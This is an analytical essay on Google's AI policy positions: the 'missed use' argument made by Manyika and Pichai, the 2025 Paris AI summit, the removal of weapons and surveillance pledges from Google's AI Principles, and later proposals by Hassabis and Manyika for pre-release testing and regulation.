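The accord does address the weakness that GovAI's reviewer had found in Google's framework, because an outside auditor would check the company's judgement. In early December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The public can check whether the companies meet that deadline, whereas the Seoul signatories had set one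 only for their frameworks.

However, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. Google has therefore agreed to choose its auditor before the deadline for the standards its controls should meet, which is an awkward order.

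## The argument that missing AI's benefits is itself a risk

Google's safety promises concern harm that AI might cause. Over the same period, the company also argued that failing to use AI is harmful, because people would go without treatments, warnings and income it could have provided. Manyika calls this "missed use", and in April 2025 he described it as the most profound of AI's risks.

The argument takes two forms. One is that a country or company that is slow to adopt AI falls behind its competitors. The other is that poorer countries never get the benefits because they lack the networks, computing power and skills. Speakers often treat the two as one, but only the first loss depends on how others are doing. If every country slowed down by the same amount, none would fall behind, whereas a village without flood warnings is no safer when the next village has none either.

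### Falling behind

In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, Google published *An AI Opportunity Agenda*, which urged governments to invest in infrastructure, train workers and spread AI through the economy. Google's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* (2024) applied the same plan to Britain. Debbie Weinstein, who runs Google in Britain and Ireland, wrote in the foreword that without concerted action the country "risks being left behind in the global race". As evidence, she noted that the United States had developed half of the world's large language models in 2023 and China 40%, and that France had set aside €2.5 billion for AI.

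Google asked the British government for a national research cloud, better conditions for building data centres, a National Skills Service and faster adoption of AI in public services. It also wanted Britain to keep a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that judged each use of AI by its risks. Most of this is a conventional programme of public investment, and much of it could help Britain whoever supplied the technology. But Google sells cloud computing and AI tools, so it would profit from several of its own recommendations. It also helped produce the headline estimate that AI could create more than £400 billion in economic value for Britain by 2030.

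Pichai made the argument at the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. Near the end of his speech, published that day as *The AI Action Summit* (Pichai, 2025), he said, "The biggest risk could be missing out." He asked for more innovators and adopters, more infrastructure, and training for workers. He also wanted governments to rely on existing laws and fill the gaps rather than write entirely new ones, and to align their rules across borders. Business Today's *Sundar Pichai At Paris AI Summit* (2025) reported that he warned that countries would be left behind if they did not use AI to become more productive.

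His hosts already largely agreed. The French government's AI commission had made 25 recommendations so that France and Europe would not "miss out on the opportunities of the AI revolution", according to an article from the business school IESE by someone who co-wrote the commission's report, and the commission's work informed the summit. In Paris, Macron and Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's digital chief, promised to cut back regulation. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported that the consistent message inside the Grand Palais was that AI's opportunities far outweighed its threats.

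A warning about falling behind can persuade every government. Google cited French spending to urge Britain to move faster, and five months later its chief executive warned in Paris about missing out. The advice is consistent, because both countries can gain from AI. But they cannot both be ahead, and the more each worries about its rank, the harder it is for either to wait for a safety test.

### Being left out

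Manyika has mostly made this argument about poorer countries. In *People understand that AI will disrupt their lives*, written in January 2024 between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, Manyika (2024) put AI's potential economic value at $17 trillion to $25 trillion. He also cited a survey of 17 countries by Google and the polling company Ipsos. Respondents expected AI to disrupt work and life but thought the disruption would be positive overall. This view was strongest in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where people also expected their countries to take part in developing the technology. Manyika spent one paragraph on the risks, mostly ones he had listed at Dreamforce, and warned about election misinformation.

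The UN advisory body he co-chaired published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that September. It found that many countries in the Global South had joined none of the existing international efforts to govern AI. The body proposed a regular policy dialogue among governments, an international scientific panel, and a global fund to help countries that lacked the means to develop or use AI. Semafor's *Global South risks becoming victim to ‘AI divide’* (2024) put the money needed at $350 million to $1 billion a year on top of existing financing. The higher figure is about 1.3% of the $75 billion that Google's parent company planned to invest in 2025.

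In an interview at a Semafor event in New York that month, Manyika warned that the existing digital divide could become an "AI divide", with some countries benefiting from AI and others left out. He said the Global South should be part of AI "both to benefit" from it and "to shape how this technology is governed". Pichai also used the phrase "AI divide" in Paris, but he spoke of access and did not mention giving poorer countries more say over the rules.

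Manyika made this argument most strongly in *Turning AI’s Opportunity into Reality for Africa* (Manyika, 2025), which he published on 3 April 2025 as a summit on AI in Africa opened. He acknowledged performance problems, misuse, misapplication and "misalignment", meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. "However, for me the most profound risk remains the risk of missed use," he wrote. He cited an estimate that AI could add up to $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030, and pointed to Google's flood forecasts in 41 African countries and its research on tuberculosis diagnosis in Zambia.

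The ranking is striking because he had signed the statement on extinction two years earlier. He may have been comparing likelihoods, since it is almost certain that AI's benefits will be missed somewhere, but not that humans will go extinct. He may also have been writing for readers who had more reason to fear exclusion. But he did not explain or qualify the ranking.

Google did not invent the idea either. In 2026 Manyika told Platformer that many members of the UN body, especially those from the Global South, had insisted on listing missed use as a risk beside misuse and misapplication. That origin makes the concern more credible than it would be as a company slogan. The same body recommended several new institutions, which shows that people who took missed use seriously could also want more international governance. Manyika thought governments had been slow to act on the body's principles.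 "We haven't made much progress," he said, although the UN General Assembly had set up the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

### What Manyika and Hassabis said in Paris

At the Paris summit, Manyika spoke on a panel about work. Another speaker, Sylvain Duranton of Boston Consulting Group, said that people in Africa and Asia were using generative AI to write code, assist with medical studies and teach English, and saw it as an opportunity. According to Context's *AI summit* (2025), Manyika expected a similar rise in AI use among marginalised groups in richer countries, though he thought austerity could limit investment in training. He also expected AI to change two-thirds of jobs over the next two decades.

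Manyika's remarks were modest. He treated access as a matter of training and public money, and he forecast that most jobs would change over 20 years, a long time by AI companies' standards.

Written coverage drew less on Manyika's joint Bloomberg interview with Hassabis. Bloomberg's story from Paris that day, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’* (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025), quoted only Hassabis. He was asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a popular model the month before and reported a training cost of $5.6 million. Hassabis said that figure seemed to cover only the final round of training, and that he saw no "new silver bullet technologies" in the company's work. If he was right, DeepSeek had not changed the economics of the field, and its success was a weak reason for Google or anyone else to hurry.

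Hassabis was more worried than either of his colleagues. He told Axios (2025) at the summit that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He thought rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, "otherwise you'll get nations competing", and he was not hopeful because countries were struggling to cooperate even on climate change. In June 2025 he again said that meaningful rules would need international cooperation, which looked "quite difficult", according to ABS-CBN's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'*.

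Manyika was talking about who gets to use AI and Hassabis about who builds it first, so they were not contradicting each other. Hassabis's view does conflict with the competitive half of Pichai's message, because telling governments that they will be left behind encourages the rivalry that Hassabis feared.

### The revised AI Principles

Six days before the summit opened, Manyika and Hassabis used competition as a reason to loosen Google's own rules. On 4 February 2025, the day Google also updated its Frontier Safety Framework, they signed a blog post announcing new AI Principles. The new version dropped the 2018 list of applications that Google would not pursue, which included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

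Google wrote the original principles after deciding not to renew a contract for Project Maven, in which the American military used AI to interpret drone videos. In the 2025 post, Manyika and Hassabis argued that AI had since become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. They said Google would still follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would consider whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

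Human Rights Watch criticised the change as a retreat from red lines Google had set for itself, and argued that it showed why voluntary principles cannot replace law. Google's employees also objected. At a staff meeting, Pichai read out a summary of their questions, which ended, "Why did we remove this section?" He referred it to Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, who said he had worked on the revision with Hassabis, Manyika and others since 2024. According to NBC Philadelphia, Walker told staff that some of the old prohibitions "don't jibe well with the more nuanced conversations that we're having now", and that people now used AI in many such situations.

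There is a reasonable case for letting a company help democracies defend themselves. A model that finds flaws in software can protect a hospital and also assist an army, and the 2018 wording may have made useful defensive work awkward. That argument explains the change on weapons much better than the change on surveillance. The old pledge covered only surveillance that broke international norms, which a government committed to human rights should not have wanted. Google can reply that its general promise to respect human rights still rules such work out, but then keeping the specific pledge would not have restricted it any further.

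The revision also replaced a prohibition with a judgement. An outsider could have checked, at least in principle, whether Google was building a weapon, but cannot easily check whether Google weighed the benefits and risks properly. Manyika and Hassabis justified the change with a version of the fear of falling behind, applied to national security. Within a week, Hassabis was in Paris warning about the effect of a race on safety. Both statements can be sincere, because someone who dislikes a race may still feel obliged to compete.

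### Whether a large benefit justifies speed

Advocates of the opportunity agenda usually quote the total value of AI, such as Manyika's $17 trillion to $25 trillion. The total is a good reason to use AI eventually, but a delay usually costs much less than that.

If a safety test delays a new model by three months, the world loses the extra benefit that model would have provided over the best existing one during that time. AlphaFold and the flood forecasts keep running in the meantime. Skipping the test would be justified only if that extra benefit exceeded the expected harm the test could have prevented.

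Sometimes the benefit of speed would be very large. If a new model could find a cure for a common disease, people would die while its release was delayed. Scientific discoveries also build on one another, so delaying one can delay many others. A badly designed rule may even keep a technology off the market permanently. These are serious points, but they depend on what a particular model can do and how long a particular test takes, and the phrase "missing out" is too general to settle either question.

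Economic evidence suggests that the speed of model releases is not currently the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. A policy brief from ENS (2026), the French École normale supérieure, cites a survey of about 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The share of their firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in the year to early 2026, yet more than 80% of managers reported no change in productivity over the preceding three years. The survey measured productivity as sales per employee, which is crude and would miss many improvements. Still, these firms already had access to AI, and most had yet to see a gain from it. Brookings cites research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that AI is more common in larger firms and that the gains depend on a firm's other capabilities.

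Manyika makes a similar argument about jobs. He told Platformer that people should not confuse the pace of the technology with "how quickly this plays out in the economy". He uses the point to calm fears of unemployment, but it also weakens Pichai's warning about missing out on AI's benefits, because if the economy absorbs AI slowly, a few months' pause before a release should do little harm.

Pichai's speech contained another reason for patience. He said the price developers pay to process the same amount of text had fallen by 97% in 18 months, from four dollars to 13 cents. A poor country that adopted AI at the end of that period therefore paid about a thirtieth of what an early adopter had paid. This suggests that a country can adopt AI late and still do well. It does not show that the whole industry should slow down, because fast competition among developers probably caused much of the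 fall in price.

### Whether wider access needs lighter rules

Manyika's list for Africa is the best test of this question because he wrote it himself and was trying to promote AI. He called for broadband and computing capacity, training, African research, networks of start-ups and investors, and international partnerships. None of these requires a government to relax its safety rules for frontier models, and neither do the UN body's fund and scientific panel. For example, a regulator in London could require months of testing for the most capable new model while a village in Ghana got faster internet.

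Google's argument against rules that differ from place to place is stronger. A company may not bother to adapt its product for a small market with unusual requirements, so people there go without. For example, Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the European Union until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions about privacy. Pichai's request for aligned rules addresses that problem. But countries could align around strict rules as well as lenient ones, and Hassabis also wanted international standards because he thought AI's dangers required them.

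Access and safety do conflict over models that anyone can download. Manyika told Platformer that Google releases its Gemma models for download partly to expand access. Developers in poorer countries can adapt such a model without paying Google for each use. But a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and users can strip out its safeguards. Hassabis told Axios that the spread of open models worsens the problem of how to stop "bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends". A sensible compromise is to release smaller models openly and restrict the most dangerous ones, though it is hard to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

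### The criticism of the summit's priorities

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement as it ended. He wanted governments to show more urgency about security risks and economic disruption, because he thought extremely capable systems might be only a few years away. *5 Notes from the Big Paris A I Summit* (2025), a New York Times column, also expressed surprise that policymakers could not seem to grasp how soon powerful AI might arrive. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Context that Vance had paid too little attention to basic safeguards, and that his "caricature of regulation" was out of touch with the businesses and people who rely on AI.

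Pichai's speech fits Amodei's description. He mentioned inaccurate answers, deepfakes, energy use and the effect on work, but not loss of control, biological weapons or any of the severe risks for which Google had just updated its framework.

The best answer to Amodei starts from Hassabis's own point that rules need broad agreement. Most countries have no frontier laboratory and have more urgent problems than the behaviour of future models. If a summit covers only those models, these countries have little reason to attend and even less to accept rules that others have written. A meeting about investment, languages and health care gives them a stake in AI, and a much larger group of governments might then agree on safety.

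The results in Paris give this hope little support. More countries signed the final statement than had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Axios noted that critics had already faulted the text for lacking enforceable commitments. The United States has most of the leading laboratories, so its refusal mattered more than the number of signatories. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House told Context that the two refusals left "a major vacuum". Google had itself rejected the case for a broad summit nine months earlier, in Lue's statement before Seoul.

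### Jobs and regulation since Paris

Manyika told Platformer in 2026 that some jobs would decline, some would grow and many more would change. He said he had reached roughly the same conclusion at McKinsey almost a decade earlier. AI could now do many more tasks, but he estimated that fewer than 10% of occupations consisted almost entirely of tasks a machine could take over. He offered to bet against anyone who predicted that half of all jobs would disappear within two years.

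He was more concerned about people who have to change jobs. He said competition from Chinese imports had eliminated about four million jobs in the United States, a small share of the total but "everything" to the workers and towns affected. He thought governments had done far too little for them, and mentioned wage insurance and help moving between jobs. He also worried about an AI divide within rich countries, since no law of economics guarantees that everyone will benefit. He gave a fuller account of what access requires than Pichai did in Paris, and much of what he described would cost public money.

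Manyika's emphasis on regulation has shifted. In September 2026 he was still telling audiences that the Global South was "a little bit more optimistic" about AI than the West (Capelouto, 2026, *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says*). But in a Bloomberg interview, he said that "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities" (Kanchwala, 2026, *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*). He also now spoke of "a race to get it right", after brushing aside a question about a race in 2023.

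If Manyika meant the sentence about capability literally, it limits how fast developers can move, which his earlier statements did not. A developer whose models had advanced beyond its safeguards would have to slow down, however large the benefits it expected. He did not say how anyone would recognise when this had happened, or who should decide.

In July 2026 Hassabis called on the United States to create a body that would test the most powerful models before their public release, Boursorama reported in *Le patron de l'IA chez Google appelle à la création d'une autorité* (2026). Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. According to Сизов (2026), in *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ*, passing the tests could later become a condition of release in the United States, and the leading developers might slow down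 together if the situation were serious enough. The plan is more concrete than anything Hassabis proposed in Paris, but it begins with one country, and he said in Paris that the rules had to be international.

Manyika is connected to the proposal but has not signed it. In September 2026 he became a director of the new DeepMind Institute, along with Hassabis and Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder. The institute republished Hassabis's essay in its first collection. Manyika signed only the introduction, and the institute tells readers not to take its essays as Google's official view.
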